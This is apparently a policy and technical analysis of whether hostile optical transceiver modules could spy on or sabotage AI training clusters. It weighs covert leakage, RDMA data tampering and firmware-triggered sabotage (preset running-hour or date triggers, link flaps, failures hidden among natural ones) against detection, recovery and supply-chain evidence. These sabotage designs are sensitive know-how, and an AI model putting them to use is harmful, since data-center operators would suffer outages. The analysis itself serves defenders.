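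Range is a harder limit because the beam weakens on the way to the cable and the reflection weakens on the way back, so the power needed rises with the fourth power of the distance. Reaching 6 meters takes 16 times the power needed at 3 meters, and reaching 30 meters would take 10,000 times as much, or about 200 watts. The strong outgoing beam can also mask the faint reflection at the receiver.

An 800 Gb/s module is a much harder target. The copper cable carried 125 million symbols per second, and a single lane of a 1.6T module carries 850 times as many. A receiver would have to capture a very wide range of radio frequencies to follow even that one lane. The fiber carries no electrical signal, and the module sits in a metal cage among racks of other electronics.

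A module could instead slowly broadcast a small amount of selected data by radio. In experiments, malware on disconnected computers has used network cables as antennas, but the signals reached only several meters. Either way, the attacker needs a receiver nearby, and anyone who can place one inside the data hall has better options than a hostile module.

#### Changes in the light

A module could leak data by slightly varying the brightness of its laser or by hiding a weak signal under the main one. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) mentions earlier hardware implants that leaked information by varying an LED's light, as well as through power use and heat.

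*Pilot-Attacks Can Enable Positive-Rate Covert Communications of Wireless Hardware Trojans* (Bakirtas, Bloch and Erkip, 2024) is a theoretical analysis of how an implant inside a radio transmitter could hide its signal. The implant first distorts the test signal that the legitimate receiver uses to measure the connection. This makes the receiver's measurement slightly wrong, and the implant hides its message within that error. The analysis found that the implant can keep sending at a steady rate without being detected. Optical receivers also adapt to their links and tolerate some noise, so something similar is conceivable, but this result applies to radio.

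An attacker who hid data in small variations in the light would have trouble getting it out of the hall. A fiber inside the hall ends at another module, whose DSP makes a clean copy of the normal data and discards those variations. The attacker would need a second hostile module there to read them, and would still have to get the hidden data out.

### Inside a hall and between sites

Links between sites give an attacker better chances at almost every step. The coherent modules on these links already do more processing than ordinary ones, so their hardware is closer to being able to read packets. The traffic is also more useful to an attacker, since it may include checkpoints, backups and finished models on their way to other data centers, all passing through a small number of links.

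The fiber also runs outside the building, where an attacker can reach it. A compromised module could hide data in variations in the light, and these could reach an attacker listening along the route because no switch in between would remove them. But an attacker who can tap the fiber and decode its signal can record all the unencrypted traffic without a compromised module. Such a module therefore helps an attacker most where it handles data before encryption.

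A site needs few coherent modules, so an operator can inspect them more closely or pay more for a trusted supplier. The hundreds of thousands of modules inside a big cluster are harder to check, but they are also in a worse position for stealing data.

### Altering the data

To alter data, a module must read it and select what to change, but it doesn't need to store much or send anything out. Tulumello and colleagues have already demonstrated this with FlexSFP, a module that rewrote the addresses in live packets at 10 Gb/s for a legitimate purpose.

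An ordinary DSP could corrupt data but could not make meaningful changes to it. Hostile firmware could degrade the signal and cause errors, but the hosts would correct most of them or reject the damaged packets, so the link would slow down or fail. To get false data accepted, an implant would have to find and change the right bytes, then update the check codes to match. The codes are easy to compute, so the hard part is again the hardware needed to read packets. Encryption that also verifies the data would keep the hosts from accepting the altered data.

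AI clusters are a tempting place to try this because they use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine's network card write into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. RDMA runs over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Marvell lists InfiniBand and Ethernet links between AI machines among the uses of its 1.6T chip.

In an RDMA write, the sender's network card sends a memory address, a length and a numeric key, followed by the data. The receiving card checks that the key is valid for that part of memory and that the packets are in order. It then writes the data, often straight into a GPU's memory, without any program examining the contents first. The key keeps out machines that don't have it, but if the traffic isn't encrypted, a module on the path could read and reuse the key.

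Changing the numbers in such a write could spoil a calculation. Training usually tolerates small random errors, since it averages results from many GPUs over many steps. A few huge values could ruin a run, but engineers would probably notice and return to an earlier checkpoint. Small, persistent changes that made a model slightly worse would be harder to trace.

Making a model misbehave in a way the attacker chose, such as giving a false answer to a particular question, is much less plausible. The implant would have to identify the relevant numbers among unlabeled data and change them consistently, while the rest of the cluster kept training on correct data. An attacker who knew that much about the training run would find it easier to tamper with the training data.

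A module that changed the address in a write could place data in the wrong part of memory. The receiving card rejects addresses outside the area that a program has opened for the key, and that area normally holds data rather than programs. The change is therefore more likely to cause a crash or a wrong result than to give an attacker control of the machine, unless the software has opened more memory than it needs.

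Program files on a storage link would be a more valuable target than gradients. If a server loaded a program over the network without checking its signature, an implant could alter the program in transit and perhaps take over the server, which would have more ways to send data out. But the implant would have to recognize a specific version of a file as it passed at 100 gigabytes a second, and a routine signature check would detect the change.

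## Could modules be used to stop or slow an AI cluster?

Yes, and sabotage would be much easier than stealing data. A module can break its own link using only its microcontroller, without reading packets, storing data or sending anything out of the building. The attacker's main problem is timing, because an ordinary module has no network address for receiving commands. The attacker would probably have to set the trigger before the module shipped. If many modules failed together, a large cluster could be down for weeks.

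### Ways to break a link

The simplest method is to switch off the laser, which hostile firmware could do without a command from the host. The link goes down almost at once, and the host reports the fault.

Hostile firmware could instead raise the error rate by slightly misadjusting the laser, the modulator or the DSP. Error correction hides the damage up to a point, then fails abruptly. If errors are random on an 800 Gb/s link, the usual code leaves a block uncorrected less than once a century when one bit in 10,000 is wrong, but more than 20,000 times a second when one in 1,000 is wrong. Engineers normally pass or fail a link by comparing its error rate before correction with the code's threshold, according to *Symbol Rate-Code Rate Trade-offs for IM/DD 200G/400G per Lane LPO Transceivers* (2026). A module could pass that test and later start losing packets after a fairly small change in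 its settings.

A link can also drop for a moment and come back, which engineers call a flap. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* notes one innocent cause, dust drifting through the light path. Flaps are hard to diagnose because the module may work perfectly when a technician tests it.

Finally, firmware could damage the module permanently, for example by erasing itself or by running the laser hard enough to wear it out. Restarting the module wouldn't help, so someone would have to replace it. Damage to other equipment is much less likely, since the host limits the module's power supply and the lasers are weak.

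### Preset triggers

*A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* notes that an implant that acts only once is hard to find in advance. This general point applies well to modules, because a buyer might test a new module for a few days, while a trigger set at 10,000 running hours would go off after about 14 months of continuous use.

Running hours are the easiest trigger to build, because the microcontroller can count them and save the total. But modules that are switched on on different days would reach the trigger point on different days. If an operator installed 500,000 modules over three months, they would fail over three months, at about 5,600 a day. That would be very disruptive, but the operator could begin replacing the rest after the first day.

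Setting the implants to trigger on a certain date would make the modules fail together, but each implant would need a way to determine the date. A module without a battery can't keep time while unpowered, so an implant that started counting at the factory would miss the weeks spent in shipping and storage. The maker could add a battery and a clock, but someone who opened the module might notice them. The implant could also use the date from the host, if the host's software supplied it.

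Temperature is a poor trigger. Modules already measure it, but it differs between halls and changes with the weather and the workload, so the implant might activate in one building and not in another, or activate by accident.

A preset trigger is also poorly suited to a state that wants to use the attack in a crisis, because the state has to choose the time months or years ahead and can't easily cancel. An implant that activated in peacetime would expose the operation and probably destroy the supplier's business abroad.

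### Could an attacker send a command?

A command from outside would solve the timing problem. It might reach a module in a few ways, most of which require the attacker to control something besides the module.

The most direct way to trigger an implant would be to send a command from the host to a vendor-specific page of the module's memory. But an attacker who controlled the host's software could also shut down the ports without any implant. A hostile maker could hide a new trigger date in a firmware update, but this would work only where the operator installed the update.

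The command could also be a pattern in the traffic. Firmware in an ordinary module can't recognize such a pattern, because the DSP doesn't read packets. The microcontroller can measure the strength of the incoming light, but this doesn't reveal traffic patterns, because an Ethernet link sends a continuous signal even when it has no data to carry. A module with altered hardware could look for a pattern in packet headers. An outsider could get packets with that pattern onto links that serve users, but normally not onto the network that connects GPUs.

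Modules on fiber that leaves the building are easier to reach. An attacker with access to the cable could vary the light in a pattern that the implant recognized, which might require only altered firmware. Inside the hall, a hostile module could signal in the same way, but only to the module at the other end of its fiber. A hidden radio receiver is also possible, but it would need extra hardware and a nearby transmitter.

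"Preset sabotage" therefore describes the threat from most data center modules more accurately than "remote disabling," which is misleading. "Remote disabling" fits solar inverters better because many of them connect to the internet.

US regulators have not always made this distinction. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) finds that compromised parts containing logic may facilitate sabotage. It cites David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who list optical transceivers among such parts and warn of "remote access, data collection, and exploitation". For ordinary modules, the sabotage claim is well founded, but remote access would need one of the routes above.

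### Why one link can hold up thousands of GPUs

Most large training runs are synchronous. The GPUs each work on part of a step, exchange results, and start the next step only when the exchange is complete. If one GPU's link is slow, all the other GPUs wait. If the link fails, the whole job may crash and have to restart from its last checkpoint.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 35 of them, or 8.4 percent, to network switches and cables. A single slow machine could hold back thousands of GPUs, and such machines were hard to find because they still worked. Even so, the run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

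Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that Meta's runs at that scale fail about every 18 minutes and that a full restart takes up to 10 minutes. This can leave only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 percent, for training. The paper's method divides the cluster into groups that each train a copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue, which raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

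The share of failures that come from links varies a lot between operators. Switches and cables caused 5.3 percent of interruptions in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Another 9 percent were communication timeouts, some of which may also have been network faults. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that link failures, caused by optical modules and network cards, were the most common type of failure in one cluster over ten months of 2025. Different hardware probably explains some of the gap.

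The harm a bad module does now depends heavily on where it sits. OpenAI and Microsoft use a protocol called MRC, which spreads each transfer over many paths and stops using a path when packets go missing. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that links between switches constantly go down and come back up during large training runs with almost no effect, so engineers give repairs a low priority. In a test, one path was set to drop 20 percent of its packets. MRC stopped using it almost immediately, and the transfer kept its full speed.

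Links between switches and network cards matter more. During a run on 50,000 GPUs, one faulty transceiver on a switch briefly took down four such links, and the whole job slowed by about 25 percent for a minute. The job survived because the four links went to four different network cards, each of which had three other links. The module in a network card carries all four of that card's links, so if it flaps, the protocol can't keep connections from failing. Araujo and colleagues see this happen occasionally in large runs.

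A saboteur would therefore do the most damage with the modules in network cards. The maker may not know whether a module will be used in a card or a switch, but the firmware could probably detect which, since cards and switches start up and read their modules in different ways.

Clusters that answer users' questions are less fragile. Their servers are divided into many groups that work separately, so a broken link usually affects only one group.

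### How many failures are normal?

An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would have to hide among natural failures. Suppose a cluster has 500,000 modules with a mean life of 5 million hours. On average, one module would fail naturally every 10 hours, or about 880 a year.

Published figures suggest that failures are more frequent than this. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes data that Meta presented in 2025, in which one type of pluggable module ran for 500,000 to 1 million hours between failures, with an average of 550,000 across the company. At Alibaba, 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and switches fail each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour, assuming a mean life of only five years per link.

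The table applies each rate to 500,000 modules, or 250,000 links.

| Assumption | One failure every | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million hours per module | 10 hours | 880 |
| Alibaba's monthly rate per link | 5 hours | 1,700 |
| Meta's average of 550,000 hours per module | 66 minutes | 8,000 |
| Five years per link, as in *MCCL* | 11 minutes | 50,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, probably in part because they count different things. A link that drops for a second counts as a failure if you measure interruptions to training, but not if you count dead modules. Converge Digest reports that Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, considers interruptions the more important measure because firmware problems and brief resets can do disproportionate harm to training.

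### Slow sabotage and sudden sabotage

At Meta's average rate, the example cluster loses about 650 modules a month. Chance alone typically moves that total by about 25, and aging, heat and new batches move it further. An implant that killed two more modules a day would add about 60 a month, which would be easy to miss. If the modules had a mean life of 5 million hours, the same attack would nearly double the monthly total, so an attack is easier to hide when modules are unreliable.

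But an attack this small would have little effect. If each of the two extra failures forced a 10-minute restart, the job would lose 1.4 percent of its time. Rerouting would reduce this loss.

Flaps would be more effective. If a cluster had 100,000 GPUs with one network card module each, and each module dropped its link once in two years on average, every module would look healthy but the cluster would lose a link about every 10 minutes. If each drop crashed the job and a restart took 10 minutes, the cluster would spend most of its time restarting. The engineers would soon know that the network was to blame. They might well suspect poor quality rather than sabotage, but they would change suppliers in either case.

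Slowdowns that don't crash anything are easier to hide because they are so common. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that network problems slow 40 to 50 percent of large training jobs, by 15 to 35 percent on average. ByteDance's automated system handled 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). With so many faults, engineers often replace a suspect part without finding out exactly what went wrong.

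The operator would notice a simultaneous attack. If 1 percent of the example cluster's modules failed within an hour, the operator would see 5,000 failures instead of the one expected at Meta's failure rate. The operator might still not know whether the cause was sabotage or a firmware bug. Salpekar and colleagues describe an accidental firmware fault that put many of Meta's solid-state drives into read-only mode and interrupted training. A hostile maker could claim that its modules had a similar fault.

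### Spotting an abnormal pattern

Large operators already collect most of the data they would need. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Baidu monitors several million transceivers. Its system examines 14 days of readings from both ends of each link, including light levels and error rates before error correction, and predicts which links will fail. In a ten-week trial, it scored 97.7 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, and it cut fault events by more than 60 percent.

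The system learned from natural faults, which often give some warning. An implant that switched off a healthy laser would give no warning. A sudden failure could therefore be a clue to sabotage, especially if the failed modules came from one maker or had similar running hours. An operator can look for such patterns by recording the maker, batch, firmware version and running hours of every module that fails.

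Hostile firmware could fake the module's own readings, but the host's count of corrected errors is harder to fake because the module doesn't produce it on most links. The module at the far end also measures the light it receives, which is a useful check if a different company made that module. Test packets can also reveal problems. OpenAI's software uses them to probe every link in the network each millisecond, so it detects lost packets regardless of what the module reports. None of these methods can find an implant that hasn't yet done anything.

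### Could a module corrupt a model without anyone noticing?

An ordinary module almost certainly couldn't do this by causing random errors. The error-correcting code repairs small errors and detects nearly all the blocks it can't repair. Each packet also carries a 32-bit checksum, which misses random damage only about once in 4.3 billion times.

Suppose a link carries 25 million packets a second and, very pessimistically, one in 1,000 is damaged in a way that the error-correcting code misses. About one damaged packet would get past the checksum every two days. But the link would also be losing 25,000 packets a second, so the operator or the network software would stop using it long before then. A module could get deliberate changes past the checksum, but only if it had packet-reading hardware.

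The known cases of silent data corruption in training mostly come from processors and servers. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta counted six such interruptions in the Llama 3 run and classed them as GPU faults. Corruption from a faulty processor is harder to catch than corruption from a faulty link because the data is already wrong when the network card computes the checksum.

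These cases show how hard silent corruption is to trace. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers came from only seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

### Recovering from a simultaneous failure

If half of the 500,000 modules came from one maker and all of those failed on the same day, the operator would lose time on the cluster but not the model, because training could resume from a checkpoint.

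Restarting the modules might bring some back if the implant had only switched off the lasers, but they would fail again if the trigger condition still held. Loading new firmware might work, but the operator would have to trust an image from the same maker, and the implant could block the update. The operator should probably plan to replace all 250,000 modules.

Rerouting would help less than it does with ordinary faults, since so many paths would be gone at once. The damage would depend on how the operator had mixed its suppliers. Suppose an operator buys a third of its modules from each of three makers, one of which is hostile. If both ends of every link use the same maker, the attack breaks a third of the links. If the operator mixes makers at random, it breaks 56 percent, because a link fails when either end does. Matching the makers on each link therefore limits the damage, but it gives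 up the independent check on light levels. Using one maker for all of a server's links also helps, because an attack then leaves some servers fully connected.

Spare stock would run out quickly. At Meta's average failure rate, a year's supply of spares for the whole cluster is about 8,000 modules, or 3 percent of the number needed. Schuman raised the idea of stocking up before a US ban, but spares from the hostile maker could contain the same implant. Unused spares would work for a while if the implant were triggered by running hours, but they might fail as soon as someone plugged them in if it were triggered by a date.

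Replacing the modules would take considerable but manageable labor. Technicians do it by hand and often have to clean the fiber ends. At five minutes each, 250,000 modules would take about 21,000 hours, or three weeks for 100 technicians working 10-hour days. Part of the cluster could be running again sooner. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle for three weeks would cost about $100 million.

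Finding enough replacements could be a much bigger problem if the attack hit many clusters. If manufacturers outside China made a third of the 42 million fast modules expected for 2025, they made about 270,000 a week. That is barely enough to repair one such cluster a week, even if every other customer gave up its orders. At that rate, replacing 5 million modules across the United States would take more than four months.

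New factories could not replace failed modules in time. Two equipment vendors told Fierce Network that even a rushed US production line would take two to three years to set up (*Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*). Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warns that a ban could leave GPUs unused because Western suppliers lack the capacity to replace Chinese production. A sudden module failure would cause the same shortage with no time to prepare.

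China could also cause much of this shortage without implants, by stopping module exports. Existing clusters would keep running but gradually use up their spares, and new clusters would be delayed. The vendors who spoke to Fierce Network suspected that dependence on Chinese modules, more than data theft, was the real reason for the proposed ban.

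## Who could tamper with a module, and has it been shown to happen?

The module's maker has the best opportunity to tamper with it, because the maker writes the microcontroller's firmware and controls assembly. Chip designers, resellers and shippers have narrower opportunities. There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone tampering with a data center module. Cases involving other products show that hardware tampering is feasible, at least on a small scale.

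### From chip design to installation

Broadcom or Marvell usually designs the DSP, and a contract factory, typically in Taiwan, manufactures it. The designer could add hidden circuits that read packets. The factory could try to do the same, but it would have to understand a design it didn't create. *Interdiction in Practice* (Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues, 2019) describes tampering during chip manufacture as difficult, slow and expensive, but cites earlier work showing that a hostile factory could do it by changing the electrical properties of existing transistors, without adding any.

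The company that designs the DSP normally writes its firmware too. It gives the module maker a finished firmware file to install, along with software for adjusting the chip's settings. If the DSP checks the file's signature, the module maker can't alter the file without the designer's key. Otherwise, the module maker could alter it, but would first have to work out how the firmware functions without seeing the source code.

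The module maker controls nearly everything else, from the circuit board's design to the microcontroller's firmware. The maker or a reseller then fills in the module's identity page with the values that the buyer's brand of switch expects, because some switches reject modules that lack them or display a warning. Resellers often do this with a small programming device. If the module accepts firmware updates over the same connection and doesn't check signatures, a reseller could also load different firmware.

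An attacker could swap or reprogram modules during shipping. Module authentication would help expose a swap but not reprogramming. After installation, the maker could tamper with a module only through a firmware update that the operator chooses to load.

### What the maker could do alone

The module maker could carry out most kinds of sabotage through the microcontroller's firmware, without help from the DSP's designer. It could also misadjust the DSP using the software that the designer supplies for tuning it. The maker presumably gets fuller manuals than the public, so it may know about debugging functions that product briefs leave out.

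Reading packets would still take a second chip or a different DSP. The American chip in a Chinese module therefore gives some protection against spying but very little against sabotage.

The DSP's designer is better placed to spy than the module maker. A Chinese agency could try to recruit an engineer at an American chip company, but that engineer would have to hide extra circuits from the colleagues who check the design. A buyer outside the United States might reasonably worry more about American pressure on Broadcom or Marvell.

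### What the Chinese state could demand

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. The law doesn't mention hidden functions in exported products, so lawyers can argue about whether it compels a company to add one. But a company that received such an order would have little chance of overturning it in a Chinese court, and the duty of secrecy would stop it from warning its customers.

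Since 2021, companies that make network products in China have also had to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of learning about them. If a module maker found an accidental flaw in its firmware, the government could know about it before most customers had a fix. The government could then use the flaw in an attack without the maker's cooperation, and the maker could truthfully deny having planted it.

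In June 2026 the Pentagon made a public claim about state influence over one module maker, Innolight, by adding it to the list of "Chinese military companies". This is called the 1260H list, after the section of the law that created it. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of already listed companies among the additions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, had recommended adding both Innolight and Eoptolink in October 2025. The June list does not include Eoptolink.

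The Pentagon's published explanation for listing Innolight is a single sentence in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which describes the company as "indirectly owned by SASAC and directly affiliated with MIIT". SASAC is the commission that oversees the Chinese state's holdings in companies. The notice doesn't give the size of the stake or describe the affiliation. It calls many other companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, contributors to China's defense industry, but not Innolight. It also makes no allegation about the security of Innolight's modules.

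Any state stake in Innolight is probably a minority one. Zhongji Innolight's *Announcement Regarding the Change in Shareholding Ratio* (2026) says the controlling shareholder, an investment company, holds 16.53 percent together with its partners. The Wire China's *Company in the News* (2026) names Wang Weixiu, a founder of the parent company, as the top shareholder. But a Chinese agency can put pressure on a company without owning shares in it, so the exact stake matters less for security than for the legal dispute over the list.

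The list also has a different purpose from product security. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* quotes the Pentagon's aim of countering "military-civil fusion", a strategy through which China's military acquires technology from companies that appear to be civilian. A company could share laser technology with the military and still sell modules it hasn't tampered with. The listing is therefore modest evidence of state influence over Innolight, but no evidence of tampering.

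China's commerce ministry rejected the June listings and accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security. Some of the listed companies have sued. The memory chip maker CXMT denies any affiliation with the Chinese military, according to *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). In late October, a US judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction against some contract restrictions tied to the list, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *中国生物科技企业起诉美国防部，要求撤销中国军事企业认定* (2026). These cases don't settle whether Innolight belongs on the list, because the Pentagon gave separate grounds for each company.

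### The cost of getting caught

A module maker would risk most of its business by cooperating in tampering. *Company in the News* (Billman) reports that Innolight earned 90 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China, and The Wire China puts its five largest customers at 75 percent of revenue. If two or three of those customers found an implant and left, the company might not recover. Suspicion alone is also expensive. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) describes suppliers trying to calm investors after reports of a possible US ban, though those reports didn't involve any discovery of tampering.

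The Chinese government also has reason to protect a successful export industry. That is a strong reason not to spy routinely, because doing so would risk the whole business for small amounts of data. It is a weaker reason not to prepare sabotage for a war, since a war would probably end those sales anyway. But the implants would have to sit in customers' equipment for months or years before the war, and a customer could find one at any time.

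An intelligence agency could recruit one or two of the company's firmware engineers without its managers knowing. The engineers would worry less than the managers about the share price, but they would still have to hide the malicious code from colleagues, and the code would have to survive later firmware revisions.

### Aiming at one customer

Mass-produced parts are hard to aim at a particular target, especially one narrower than a company. Innolight has so few large customers that it presumably knows which company will receive most of its batches, and the coding step is a convenient point to load different firmware for a particular buyer. Reaching a particular building is harder, and reaching a particular link is harder still, because the buyer's staff decide where each module goes. Modules sold to NVIDIA may end up in any of its customers' clusters.

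This is a serious obstacle to theft, because a spying module has to be on a link that carries something worth stealing. Sabotage requires much less precise targeting, because an attacker who wanted to slow American AI development could put the same implant in every module for American buyers and accept that some would end up in storage or in unimportant networks.

Billman lists Huawei and Alibaba among Innolight's customers, so a Chinese attacker who put an implant in every module would also risk shutting down Chinese clusters. The maker could avoid this by loading different firmware on exported modules, but anyone who compared the firmware in an exported module and a domestic one of the same model might notice the difference.

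### Factories abroad and Western brands

The Wire China reports that Innolight, which already has production lines in Thailand, plans to invest $700 million in a plant in Vietnam. Making modules outside China does little to reduce the risk from firmware if engineers in China still write it, because the factory loads whatever file it receives. Moving assembly abroad might make it harder to add a hidden chip, since more people outside China would handle the boards and parts lists, but the managers would still answer to the same parent company.

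Moving the engineering out of China would help more. Innolight's overseas arm, TeraHop, handles research and development as well as sales for foreign markets. If a team outside China wrote the firmware and held the only signing key, the Chinese state would have less direct control over the code. Buyers would need proof of this arrangement, because the parent company could otherwise ask for the key.

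US rules are increasingly based on factory location. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that the FCC's recent restrictions on drones, routers, robots and inverters depend on where the equipment is made, regardless of who owns the manufacturer. Location is a poor guide to who could tamper with a module, because a Thai factory might belong to an American company that writes its own firmware or to a Chinese company that sends its firmware from Suzhou.

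A Western brand doesn't remove the risk either, because changing a module's label and identity page leaves the rest of its firmware as it was. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, by the component distributor Fusion Worldwide, cites an estimate that the Chinese manufacturers Innolight and Eoptolink supply about 60 percent of NVIDIA's 800 Gb/s modules.

The brand owner can reduce the risk by writing the microcontroller's firmware itself, or by reviewing the source code and building the image from it. In either case, it would keep the signing key. The manufacturer could still add hardware or load a different image at the factory, so the brand owner would also have to check finished modules. A Western brand helps incidentally, because the manufacturer may not know who the final customer is.

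Schuman notes that Western manufacturers often use Chinese components. Most of these, such as lenses, circuit boards and metal housings, can't run code. A Chinese microcontroller would be more of a concern, but its maker would have to plant something useful without controlling the firmware that the module maker later loads.

### Has anyone found a malicious module?

No one has publicly reported a confirmed case of a Chinese transceiver supplier gaining access to a customer's data, according to Fusion Worldwide. The company sells transceivers, so it has an interest in calming buyers, but people who take the risk seriously don't cite a case either. Schuman calls the concern valid but hypothetical for now. Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman of rumors that Chinese hardware contained hidden malicious functions, but the article gives no example involving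 a transceiver. The Russian module with a built-in Linux computer could spy on traffic, but its maker advertised that ability.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against widespread data theft than against sabotage. Modules that were sending out stolen data would create unexplained packets or other traces, and large operators watch their networks closely. If Chinese modules had been doing this widely for years, someone would probably have noticed. A dormant implant does nothing unusual until it is triggered, so the normal operation of millions of modules is very little evidence against sabotage.

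Taking modules apart could reveal a dormant implant, but only if the attacker had used it widely. Suppose a laboratory examines 100 modules and would recognize any implant in them. If one module in 100 has an implant, the laboratory has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If the attacker altered only one in 10,000, the chance is about 1 percent. Real laboratories would also miss some implants, particularly in firmware they can't read.

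A discovery of tampering might also stay secret. An operator might prefer to replace the modules quietly, and an intelligence agency might want to protect its sources. But US officials who want a ban would benefit from publishing a clear case of tampering, and they don't appear to have done so. This is mild evidence that they don't have one.

### Intercepted shipments

The best-documented example of tampering in the supply chain is by the US National Security Agency (NSA). An internal NSA document from 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers being shipped to its targets. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the agency, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph in the document shows people opening a box with Cisco's logo. Swierczynski and colleagues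 cite the journalist Glenn Greenwald's claim that the NSA altered the firmware of Cisco routers.

The NSA's method could reach a chosen target because staff picked a parcel already addressed to it. The method also didn't need the manufacturer's help, so it could work against modules from any country. But it took skilled labor for each shipment, so altering the hundreds of thousands of modules in a big cluster would be very slow. An attacker might instead use it on the few coherent modules that connect two sites. Unlike ordinary modules, the routers the NSA altered could contact the agency on their own.

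### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. According to the article, they did this at subcontractors' factories in China, and the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If true, this would be a close precedent for a hostile module, because the operatives added hardware to a mass-produced product at the factory.

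Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

The Supermicro report therefore shouldn't count as a confirmed case. It also gives little reason to think such an attack is impossible, since most of the dispute was about whether this one had happened. If tampered boards had gone to 30 companies, though, it would be surprising that none has been shown publicly after eight years.

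### An implant in a secure USB drive

Swierczynski and colleagues demonstrated a hardware implant in the Kingston DataTraveler 5000, a USB drive that encrypts everything it stores. The drive was certified under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption products. In their scenario, an attacker intercepts the drive in the mail, alters it and later steals it from its owner.

An FPGA inside the drive encrypts the data. It loses its configuration when the power goes off, so a small processor reloads it at every start. The researchers heated the drive's protective resin to 200°C, scraped it away with a sharp tool and recorded the configuration as the processor sent it. They then found the same configuration, along with the processor's firmware, in a separate memory chip with no read protection.

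The FPGA's manufacturer doesn't publish the format of its configuration files, so the researchers had to work out enough of it to find the circuits that performed AES-256 encryption. They changed these circuits to make the calculation linear, which lets an attacker undo it by solving simple equations. An attacker who had 32 pieces of data in both original and encrypted form could decrypt everything on the drive.

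The owner would probably not notice, because the altered drive could still decrypt whatever it had encrypted. Preparing the attack was difficult, but the researchers estimate that carrying it out would then take about a day.

A hostile module maker would have an easier start than these researchers, since it has its own source code and doesn't have to break into a sealed product. Swierczynski and colleagues also consider it relatively easy to change a microcontroller's firmware if nothing prevents reading it and the device doesn't test itself. They succeeded against a certified drive, which is a reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a particular device is unaltered.

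The demonstration is weaker evidence that someone could steal data through a module. The drive's FPGA already processed all the owner's files, and the researchers could rearrange its circuits by changing a file. The circuits in an ordinary module's DSP can't be rearranged this way. The drive also stored all the data until the attacker came back for it, so the attacker didn't have to select what to steal or find a way to send it out.

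## How does the risk compare with Huawei network equipment, port cranes and solar inverters?

An ordinary module is much harder for its maker to reach after delivery than a Huawei base station, a Chinese port crane or a solar inverter. Those products often have their own connection to the outside world, which their makers may use for maintenance. A module has no such connection, which removes most of the risk of spying and remote shutdown, but it could still fail on a preset date.

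People in the US debate often treat these products as one problem, so it helps to compare them on the same five points: whether the product has its own outside connection, whether the maker services it remotely, what it can monitor or control, what investigators have found, and how easily the owner can replace it.

### Huawei network equipment

Huawei makes the equipment that runs phone and broadband networks, from the base stations that exchange radio signals with phones to the core systems that set up calls and route data. This equipment reads packets as part of its normal work. It has network addresses so that operators can manage thousands of sites from a few control rooms, and makers commonly log in to diagnose faults when an operator allows it. A hostile maker of this equipment would therefore already have nearly everything a hostile transceiver maker lacks, including readable traffic,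 processors that can search it and a network that can carry copies away.

The best public evidence about Huawei's products comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. HCSEC opened in 2010 and had 38 staff at the end of 2018. Huawei owns the centre, but the staff need UK security clearances, and a board led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversees them. The staff can read Huawei's source code, which few buyers of any network product can do.

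The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. HCSEC evaluated 39 products in 2018 and told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic, such as default passwords and memory errors in software that outsiders could reach. Newer versions still contained some serious flaws found in earlier evaluations.

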